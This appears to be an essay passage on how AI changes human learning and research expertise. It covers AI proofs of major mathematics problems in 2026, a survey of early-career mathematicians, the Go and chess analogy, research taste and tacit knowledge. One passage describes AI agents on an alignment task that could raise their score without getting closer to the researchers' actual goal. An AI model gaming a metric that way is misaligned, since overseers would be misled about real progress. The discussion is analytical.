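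A proper test on scientists would be slow but not especially difficult. Doctoral programmes could introduce AI agents a year apart, in random order, as Li and colleagues did with university classes. Two years later, examiners could give each student a set of flawed studies and count how many faults they find on their own.

### What decides whether people learn

Most of this evidence fits the idea that people learn the parts of a task they do themselves. Nobody has tested this directly, because researchers can decide who gets a chatbot but not how much each person thinks. Fan distinguishes how a tool offers help from how much of the thinking its user does. A person can click through hints without effort or work hard to check a finished answer, as the two engineers who scored 86% did.

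The approach that worked best in the trials Fan reviews had learners do all the practice themselves. Kumar and others had 968 people practise responding with empathy, while AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. The participants improved by about one standard deviation, three times the gain in Li's trial, though on a much narrower skill.

Making learners do everything themselves can also fail. In a term-long trial by Alsaiari and others, students who received only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than students whom the AI told what to fix. Students who received both revised the most. Beginners often don't know enough to act on a question such as "Is your argument convincing?", so they need some answers as well.

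This may be why people who are already skilled sometimes learn more from AI. Contractor and Reyes mention a study by Autor and others in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Afterward, senior lawyers did better work without the assistant, but junior lawyers didn't. In the Japanese colonoscopy study, too, only the doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. A senior lawyer can presumably see why the AI's wording is better than their own, while a junior one sees only a finished draft. If that is the reason, newcomers won't become experts just by studying AI's work, and will first need to do a good deal of work themselves.

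Newcomers' incentives matter at least as much as the design of the tool. Students in the successful trials were there to learn, and most faced a test without AI. When Anthropic sorted 574,740 student conversations with its chatbot, however, nearly half were a request and an output with little further engagement, although Fan notes that this doesn't reveal how much the students learned. A junior researcher has less reason than a student to do things the slow way, because employers and supervisors mostly see the finished work, and a newcomer who lets AI do all of it may look like the most productive person in the group.

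## What is happening in mathematics, where AI now proves the leading results?

Doctoral students in mathematics learn to do research mainly by proving small theorems, and later get jobs mainly by proving larger ones. In 2026 AI overtook people at proving theorems, so young mathematicians must decide whether to keep training for work that AI may already do better.

### From May to November

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed, with an equation short enough for a tweet. Howlett (2026) writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few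 months earlier such a result could have won a young mathematician a coveted job.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* still argued in August that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and the first anyone had solved in 20 years. Howlett reports that mathematicians had used both OpenAI and Anthropic models, and a dispute over authorship began at once.

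On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, though it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven. People still supplied the problems, but someone who can submit 4,000 at once has little need to choose among them.

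On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution, and hundreds of published results assume it is true. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve it. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on young mathematicians, says the proof took about six weeks. It also says that a month before the announcement, Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, expected people and AI to prove the hypothesis together around 2050.

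### How much of the Riemann proof do people understand?

Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof, but no paper. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, both put its length at around 17 million lines. Reading it at a line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library announced within a day that they had full confidence in the proof. Yates explains that the checks also confirmed that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis, without changing any definitions.

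Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can explain why. Alpöge writes that he released a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He had dreamed of solving the problem since he was a student, and he steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Near the end Claude far outpaced him, and the argument moved into a part of number theory where he has little expertise. For some steps his note paraphrases a summary by Claude, which he warns might make no sense.

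A version of the Riemann hypothesis proof in ordinary mathematical language would be little help for now, because it would be 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Readers have at least worked out the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is an estimate about primes. It shows that a certain combination of sums over the primes up to *x*, measured from its expected value, stays below

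*x*^(1/2 + 9ε)

for any small ε, throughout stretches of numbers that begin as far out as one likes. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, these sums would at some point have to exceed the limit. The steps from the estimate to the hypothesis use methods that number theorists know well. The estimate itself uses chains of about √*x* linked constructions, and the guide mostly traces it to particular lines of code. In total it maps 107 named statements, in an archive of 175,187 files.

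This gap in understanding could close quickly. Alpöge expects others to find much shorter arguments soon, and DeepTech reports that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere started writing a readable guide within days. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Jack Thorne's talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). But the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and mathematicians are unlikely to put the same effort into each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, so someone will have to choose which proofs are worth understanding.

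### Would young mathematicians stay?

Three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed early-career mathematicians because the public debate had mostly involved famous mathematicians with secure jobs. Their paper, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions, collected between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics and in the United States.

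Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The table adds figures from the survey's charts, as reported in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). A tenure-track job can lead to a permanent post.

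| Topic | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

Respondents use AI even though most dislike it. Among those who described how they use it, 85% search the literature with it, 68% look for mistakes and 54% prove particular results. Only 13% have used it to produce a complete proof. Of the 181 with a paid subscription, 62% pay for at least part of it themselves.

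Brandenberger and coauthors describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They asked colleagues at other universities to pass it on, and it also spread through group chats, so the response rate is unknown. Anxious people had more reason to answer, which would make the results too gloomy. But nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the Riemann proof, so the mood may have worsened since.

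The 69.9% figure is also a weak guide to how many people will leave, because it counts a drop in someone's chance of staying from 95% to 90% the same as a drop from 60% to 10%. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so.

The question about staying didn't ask for a reason either, and AI may not be the only one. *Before the Exodus* surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists after major changes to American science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to remain in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. Funding may also have discouraged some of the mathematicians from staying, although their other answers suggest AI was the main reason.

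### What AI changes in their daily work

Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the written answers, chosen at random. The published answers can't show how common an experience is, but they help explain why so many respondents have lost motivation.

Many respondents fear that AI will solve their problem first. One worries about spending two months on a well-known conjecture only for someone to solve it with a single prompt, and has been reluctant to start at least two projects for this reason. Another writes that people can no longer publish partial results, because somebody may quickly use AI to settle the whole question. A third's only idea is to work on problems that aren't in the literature, and even that doesn't feel safe. These people still choose their own research questions, but AI already influences the choice, because they avoid famous or long-term problems that it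 might solve first.

The same fear makes people share less. One research group showed a visiting graduate student unfinished work, including a problem the group had agreed to tackle with little help from AI. The student later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Other respondents are now afraid to discuss their work in progress, and one says papers can no longer safely mention open problems or future directions. Newcomers pick up much of their tacit knowledge from conversations about unfinished work, so they may learn less even if they never use AI themselves.

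Some doctoral students feel forced to use AI. One avoids it, believing it would harm their development as a mathematician, but sees students who use it publish more. Another's supervisor expects heavy use, which leaves less time for learning slowly. A third would happily follow a field-wide limit on AI but feels unable to hold back alone. Students could all prefer slower training and still not get it, because anyone who chooses it risks losing jobs to those who don't.

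Respondents also describe what they miss when AI does the difficult work for them. One who sometimes asks AI to explain an argument step by step writes, "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider", because each time it gets harder to work through the next one alone. Another spent two weeks on a technical lemma and got it wrong, then watched AI immediately find a much shorter proof. That person has stopped proving such lemmas and now concentrates on concepts, but doesn't know whether this is a good thing. These self-reports don't measure how well people perform unaided, but they fit Shen and Tamkin's finding that engineers learned less when AI solved their coding problems for them.

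Beginners may lose mentors as well as tasks to AI. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations, which AI could do now. That work gave the respondent a project and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Another has noticed professors sending students to AI when the students wanted human guidance. A third, whom several professors asked to check AI-generated proofs, felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker".

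Other respondents report benefits. They can clear up a question about a paper at once rather than wait to meet their supervisor. One has several projects under way and spends more time formulating problems and working out how the pieces fit together. Another no longer spends days proving a lemma and thinks more about how to organise and generalise ideas. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, who used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether any of it would help. AI now points him to the results he needs, and he feels "more focused, more motivated" when he reads them.

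Neckrasov still does the reading himself, and this way of using AI harmed learning least in the experiments with students and engineers. Literature search is also the most common use of AI in the survey, so we can't assume that most young mathematicians have stopped thinking for themselves.

Some of these benefits have drawbacks. One respondent feels less daunted by unsolved problems because AI always offers somewhere to start, but has overlooked obvious ideas that weren't among its suggestions. It is hard to look for another idea when several are already available. This is a small example of how someone can begin to hand over the direction of their research while still formally choosing it. The respondent who now spends more time on the big picture expects AI to take over that work too, perhaps within a year.

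### Could mathematics die out?

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (5 October 2026) quotes a warning that "if we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years". It reports that two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people in Berkeley that the students might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

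Mathematics would die out only if people stopped entering it and also lost their lead over machines. Romero, who calls the survey results "what a dying field looks like", thinks those who leave won't be there to help later generations. One respondent expects human understanding of mathematics to shrink even if AI can answer any mathematical question, because universities will then fund fewer people to study it. Another imagines an administrator choosing between paying a postdoc $40,000 a year and giving a professor $2,000 of AI use.

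So far the evidence points to weaker recruitment rather than the extinction of the field. Few respondents had decided to leave, and universities will need people to teach mathematics for some time, which DeepTech thinks will protect the current generation for a few years. One respondent predicts that if AI solves all the concrete problems, mathematics will attract different people. Romero also says that the mood is changing weekly and that students may feel better once the situation settles. Still, mathematics consists of many small specialities, and one with a dozen experts could disappear within a generation even if the field as a whole survived.

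### From proving theorems to understanding them

Other mathematicians argue that their main purpose has always been to produce human understanding rather than theorems, a view William Thurston set out in a 1994 essay. Ng, a doctoral student, defends this view in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026) and recalls one of Thurston's examples. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this was because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it. The Riemann proof leaves mathematicians in a similar position on a far larger scale.

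Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, illustrates the argument with his own work. He considers one result in an unpublished paper among his best, although he found it easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true, then inventing definitions that made it simple to express. Other mathematicians later developed those definitions in a 700-page book, and one of the definitions helped Bessis solve a classical problem. His reputation comes from solving that problem, but he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. On this view, AI threatens the system that credits mathematicians for theorems, but not necessarily the purpose of their work.

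At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao suggested that mathematicians assume AI will soon do a reasonable share of their tasks and ask what they want from mathematics in that case (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). He also spoke of a crisis in the field's values and practices. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration against a "severe misalignment" between the AI industry and mathematics, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026).

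Opinion was just as mixed at a Royal Society meeting in London in the autumn, which more than 750 people followed online. Ben Green of Oxford, one of the organisers, opened it by saying that mathematics could have a golden age but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat (Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026)). Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, thinks the anxiety doesn't entirely match reality, partly because mathematicians have never agreed on whether their goal is to discover new mathematics or to help people understand it.

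### Would people want to spend a career explaining proofs?

The MIT students asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion" became the main creative task. They defined this as everything between a computer confirming a proof and the community deeply understanding it, such as giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks. DeepTech reports that more than half said they would rather leave.

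This result seems odd because a field devoted to understanding ought to suit the respondents. When they chose their favourite aspects of mathematics, deep understanding of a field and the creation or appreciation of beauty both came ahead of solving problems.

One respondent helps to explain the contradiction by comparing reading an AI's proof to crossing a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who has never climbed down into the valley doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. Before AI, some mathematician had always made that climb and could describe it to the rest. If understanding comes largely from failed attempts, mathematicians can't give up proving theorems and keep the understanding. The experiments on learning give this some support, since people generally learned the parts of a task they did themselves. But none of those experiments involved research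 mathematics, and mathematicians have always learned most of what they know from other people's proofs.

The survey's definition is also narrower than what Bessis has in mind. Digesting a proof starts from a finished result, whereas Bessis started from a vague sense that a theory was missing. Young mathematicians might turn down a job digesting proofs and still want to look for missing theories. The geometer Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, expects machines to find answers first and people then to work out the reasons and ask new questions. According to DeepTech, he believes taste in choosing problems will become the ability that nobody can replace.

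Predictions of this kind have held up poorly in 2026. Alpöge says that Claude filled in routine details of the Riemann proof and also proposed how long its chain of constructions should be, an idea that he expects to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". AI is still bad at explaining its proofs, so people are needed to explain them, though perhaps not for long. One survey respondent lost several weeks to an AI-generated paper that its human authors couldn't clarify either.

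Someone would also have to pay people to digest proofs. One respondent doubts that anyone will fund this on a large scale and suspects that the idea appeals mostly to professors with permanent jobs. Universities have long hired people for proving things first, and hiring rules would have to change before a young mathematician could safely specialise in explanation. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that mathematicians depended on kings and nobles for centuries, and that royal academies and research universities came later. Mathematics could also survive the loss of its present system of jobs, but perhaps with far fewer people, and so less capacity to judge what AI produces.

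### What enrolment and funding could show

It is too early to tell from figures on applications, enrolment and departures, because the biggest results are only months old. American doctoral programmes mostly take applications in December and January, so the first students to apply since the Riemann proof will start in autumn 2027. People who decided in September to leave academia may well finish their degrees first, and their departures will show up in the records over several years.

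When the figures are available, applications will be a better measure of student interest than enrolment. A department that receives half as many applications can still fill every place. Enrolment could also fall because a university cut the department's funding, even if just as many students wanted to come. Comparing mathematics with fields that AI has affected less would help to separate AI's effect from that of general cuts to science budgets.

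In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million programme to hold workshops, check AI-assisted results and develop common standards. The programme also includes access to AI models. DeepTech quotes a commenter on Tao's blog who estimated that the sum would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and complained that most of it would go to checking AI's output rather than to long-term jobs.

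## Does the record of Go and chess apply when AI also chooses the questions?

Go and chess players improved while studying with machines far stronger than themselves, and at least five features of the games may have helped. Tournaments bar engines during play, the public pays to watch people, an engine can score any move immediately, strong engines are cheap and open, and the player still makes every choice. Nobody has measured how much each feature contributed. The table shows how far each is present in three kinds of research in late 2026.

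| Condition in Go and chess | Mathematics | Laboratory science | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaments bar engines | No, outside exams | Partly, since much bench work still needs human hands | No, companies encourage AI use |
| People pay to watch people | Hardly | No | No |
| An engine scores every move at once | For proofs, but not for questions | Rarely | Only where someone has set a target |
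| Strong engines are cheap and open | Partly | Partly, as AI is cheap but experiments often aren't | Partly, as companies hold back some models |
| The player makes every choice | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

### Rules, audiences, scores and access

The ban on engines during games gives players a reason to learn from them. A professional can study with KataGo but has to compete without it. Researchers rarely have to work without AI. A mathematician can publish a theorem however they found it, and young mathematicians who avoid AI fear losing jobs to those who don't. At AI companies, working with AI is now routine. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

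Engines didn't put grandmasters out of work, because spectators want to see a contest between people. Someone who funds a search for a battery material wants the material, whether a person or an AI finds it. Mathematics is a little closer to the games, since many mathematicians value human understanding for its own sake, but it isn't clear who would pay for that on a large scale. Alignment research has no spectators, though a company may still pay people to check its AI if it believes people must be involved.

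Go and research differ even more in how choices are scored. A Go engine can rate a player's move and every rejected alternative within seconds. In mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but no program can confirm that the theorem was worth proving. Part of the evidence that Bessis's definitions were valuable came later, in a 700-page book that other people wrote about them.

Some laboratory science is getting faster. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that designs psychology experiments, recruits participants online and revises its theories to fit their answers. Most laboratory sciences can't collect their data online in an afternoon. In one set of experiments, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random, and the system's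 theories predicted their answers better than leading published theories did. But nobody knows the true theory of how people make such judgements, so the comparison shows only which theory predicts better.

Alignment researchers can get quick scores if they set a target first. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Unlike a Go player who gets closer to winning by raising the win rate, these agents could raise their score without getting much closer to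 what the researchers wanted.

Go professionals improved markedly only once they could run an engine themselves, so access matters. Research AI is cheap compared with people. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental design, attempts by the best model cost $282 on average, while attempts by human experts cost $9,123, including salary. But OpenAI produced its October mathematics with an unreleased model, so outsiders could read the manuscripts but not question the model that wrote them.

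### The player still decides

Every Go professional still decides which openings to study and chooses each move they play. Their record therefore shows what happens when people learn from a stronger system, but gives almost no evidence of what happens when they let it decide for them.

The limited evidence isn't encouraging. Professional Go players improved only slightly in the 19 months when they could see AlphaGo's choices but couldn't test their own ideas against an engine. People who read a monthly report on what an AI decided to study would be in a similar position, except that the professionals still played their own games. But this was one short period, and the professionals had few AlphaGo games to learn from.

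Go players also never choose the goal, because the rules fix it. Choosing a move is much more like choosing the next experiment in a project than choosing the project. So even players who make every decision practise only part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the same part. When they hid the scoring rule on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the best expert's efficiency to 0.54 times. With four tasks the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had known the rule. But hiding the rule makes the tasks more like choosing one's own questions, because researchers who do that seldom have a scoring rule.

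For now, people still choose most research questions. Prystawski and colleagues picked the three areas of psychology that their system studied, and they supplied its starting theories. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading AI companies that found no sign that any of them left its research agenda or budget to agents. OpenAI says it wants people to keep this role, and expects choosing worthwhile goals to remain one of their main jobs in the long run (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

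That may be hard to sustain if AI becomes better at deciding. Anthropic calls research taste a human advantage "for now" and suggests that AI may acquire it, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. The company found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures are evidence that models are improving, but not that they choose better than people overall. If they eventually do, a company will lose time whenever a person overrules the AI for a worse idea, and people will have fewer chances to practise.

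### How people learn to choose questions

School science hardly teaches research taste. Samsonau and Pearce (2026), in *The Research Guide*, point out that in a typical school experiment the teacher already knows the question, the method and the expected result. Such experiments leave out the judgement that research requires because teachers can't grade it against an answer key. Even the world's largest science fair for schools expects a well-formed question before a project starts. Doctoral students learn to find questions by working on open problems beside an expert.

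Scientists take on the choice of questions gradually. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined scientists' own statements of what they contributed to papers. Junior scientists mostly did technical work, such as running experiments. The share of conceptual work, such as coming up with ideas, rose until they led projects themselves. AI may be changing this path in two ways. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. But juniors who used AI led projects about 1.4 years sooner, so they began choosing questions earlier. AI may not have caused either difference, since ambitious juniors may also be quicker to adopt new tools.

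People seem to develop research taste by choosing questions and seeing how they turn out. A student expects a question to be fruitful, spends three months on it and finds out whether it was. If it wasn't, a good supervisor can explain which sign should have led the student to drop the project in the second week. Over many such projects, the student's expectations become more accurate.

Researchers make far fewer major choices than Go players. A professional makes about a hundred moves in one game, while a researcher who spends two years on each major question will choose about 20 in a career. Luck also affects whether each project succeeds. Suppose one researcher picks questions that succeed 30% of the time, and another picks questions that succeed 20% of the time. After 20 projects each, we would expect six successes and four, but the second researcher would do at least as well as the first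 nearly 30% of the time. Each would need about 150 projects before the difference could be clearly distinguished from luck. For the same reason, it is hard for a researcher to tell from their own results whether a new way of choosing questions works better than the old one.

Single experiments are noisy too. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 AI experiments nine times each to see how much the results varied. They estimated that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's average result would make errors at least a third as large as those of someone who always predicted a repeat of the last score.

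Go's rules settle who won a game, but in research it may not even be clear whether an idea has succeeded. In Kanke's study, AI agents proposed experiments and stated in advance what result would count as success. Four of them tested the same idea, that a language model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three required a difference of at least 5 percentage points and met it. The fourth required 8 and fell short, although AI reviewers thought that all four results supported the idea.

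Researchers also rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen another question, whereas a Go player can ask the engine about any move. With so little feedback, people who stop choosing questions would probably find it hard to regain their taste. But for the same reason, human taste may not be very good, in which case AI could overtake it fairly easily and people would have less to lose. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) argues that a language model might acquire research intuition more efficiently by reading countless papers than people do through experience.

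### Does AI narrow what people study?

AI could also narrow the range of questions that people consider. Hao and colleagues looked for this in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, of which about 311,000 used AI. They mapped the papers so that similar ones lay close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread. Batches of papers that used AI typically spread 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that built on the same AI-using paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same paper without AI.

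The main reason seems to be that scientists used AI most on topics with plentiful data. A topic's funding and earlier impact made little difference. Hao and colleagues compare these scientists to climbers who all take the same route up a popular mountain and might miss a higher one.

The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, although the abstract describes it as a shrinkage in the topics that science covers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, too few to have shrunk science as a whole by that much. Papers that share a method may also lie closer together because they use the same vocabulary. Measuring papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the gap is specific to AI. One result was in the opposite direction, since the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited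 a non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and that they miss AI use that papers don't mention.

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) compares the risk of such narrowing to that of monoculture in farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but lets one pest destroy the whole harvest. Scientists could come to favour the questions and methods that suit AI. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than observations of behaviour because they were easier to run online. Scientists could also rely on one AI's point of view in place of many people's. Those from different backgrounds tend to choose different topics, so a field would then study a narrower range of them.

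Messeri and Crockett worry most that a flood of new results could convince scientists that they were exploring every testable idea when they were exploring only those that AI can test. Messeri and Crockett offer an argument rather than a measurement, but they identify a weakness in human oversight, because checking an AI's answers doesn't reveal the questions that nobody asked.

Go players converged too, with the top four corner patterns rising to 37% of play. This probably did them little harm, because the engine's top-ranked moves win more games. But if a whole research field shared an AI's mistake about which questions mattered, the field might take years to discover it.

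One objection is that this evidence concerns AI as a tool for studying questions that people chose. The methods Hao and colleagues found most often were mainly older ones, such as image classifiers. An AI that directed research could look for neglected questions and collect the missing data. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that AI can broaden research when it supplies data. In July 2021 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early-stage drug development showed no such shift.

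Letting AI pick its own topics is a closer test of it as a research director. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six AI models the computer science literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. In automated research, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covered 36 kinds of task when it chose its own topics, while the same number of human papers covered 200. The model covered 125 when the researchers assigned a topic to each proposal, and 192 when it could also consult earlier proposals. The narrowness is therefore fairly easy to reduce if someone assigns the topics. Zhong and colleagues assigned them largely in proportion to how often past papers had covered each one, which would tend to keep a field's attention where it already was.

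They also conclude that AI lacks human research taste, because its proposals matched the ideas in human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. But similarity to human ideas doesn't measure quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings from human reviewers. The ratings are better evidence, and they put the expected success of human ideas at 71 out of 100 and that of AI proposals at 50. But the human ideas had already led to finished papers, and the reviewers correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as coming from AI, which may have influenced their scores. Most of the models were also smaller than the leading ones.

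Stronger models can converge as well. Kanke gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language technology and asked for five experiments on each. Every model worked once alone and once as a team of copies. One paper's appendix contained an argument that its method was correct, and in all eight attempts by the four larger models, the first proposal was to check that argument. Of the 415 proposed experiments, 44% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups. The study didn't test people, who might have converged on the same ideas.

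### Could AI teach people to choose better?

The best argument for the analogy is that AI could give researchers what engines gave Go players. It could score their proposals immediately and explain its own preferences. It could also run experiments so quickly that people would get far more practice at choosing them.

People already run more experiments. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August 2026, though the company also had more computing power than before. Kanke's AI agents had at most 45 minutes on one chip for each experiment. At that rate, the 150 bets that separated good taste from luck in the earlier example would take less than five days. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good taste, people could spend most of their time setting direction while Claude does the rest. If so, people who keep choosing the questions and let AI do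 the experiments could get more practice than any earlier generation of researchers, but they would lose that practice if they let AI choose too.

However, people who run quick experiments mainly learn to choose quick experiments. Nobody can rerun a five-year research programme in an afternoon, and people who get used to fast answers may avoid questions that take longer to answer.

Kanke's study also suggests a way to practise. Researchers normally run only the experiments they like best, but Kanke attempted every one, including those the agents had ranked last, and published the forecasts and results. A supervisor could turn these into exercises in which students rank five experiments and write down what they expect from each before seeing all the outcomes. Students would then learn about the options they had rejected, as Go players do from an engine. However, three AI models judged how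 valuable each experiment was, so students could be checking their rankings against wrong answers.

Researchers have begun to build systems that score research ideas and papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models, after training, outperformed leading ones at predicting which of two ideas would work better. With further training, they could also explain their predictions coherently. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from signals such as citations to compare papers, and a second model that learned to propose ideas the first rates highly. Citations partly reflect fashion, so a student who practised with such a model might learn to predict what will be popular rather than what is worth knowing.

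No known system scores research as reliably as KataGo scores Go. In Kanke's study, an agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but not detectably more often than the first experiment the agent had written down. Students might also pick up bad habits from AI. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the best human experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

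These projects test or train the taste of AI models. Nobody appears to have trained people in this way and tested whether they became better at choosing experiments. A doctoral programme could try it by having half its students spend an hour a week ranking experiments and predicting the results, while the other half read an AI's rankings and its reasons for them. A year later, both groups would choose among new experiments without AI. If the second group chose as well as the first, people might be able to hand research direction to AI and keep their own taste by following its decisions closely.

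## Can lost research expertise be rebuilt?

A person who has let a skill lapse can probably relearn it faster than they first learned it. Relearning may be harder for a whole field, because its experts may have retired without teaching anyone. Newcomers then have to reconstruct the skill from whatever the experts left behind. A few technical communities have had to do this, or have tried to learn a skill without a teacher.

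### Lasers that nobody could build from papers alone

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them had succeeded using published papers alone. Every laboratory with a working laser had been in contact with people who had already built one, through visits, phone calls or moves of staff. Advice from someone who knew about the laser but hadn't built one was not enough, and some laboratories failed even with expert help.

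Collins later gave an example of what the papers left out. The wires joining the laser's heavy capacitors to its electrodes had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show how far apart to put the parts. People who copied the layout of a working laser kept the wires short without realising that it mattered, so they couldn't have mentioned it in a paper.

Nobody had lost this knowledge, because the people who had built lasers could still pass it on in person. Collins's study is a warning about what would happen if they were gone and only the papers survived, but it applies mainly to new technology. Companies later sold TEA lasers ready-made, so people can evidently turn much of their know-how into designs and instructions once they know what matters.

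### Could people forget how to design nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons, which most people assume the world can never unlearn how to make. They argued that if all design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. After perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

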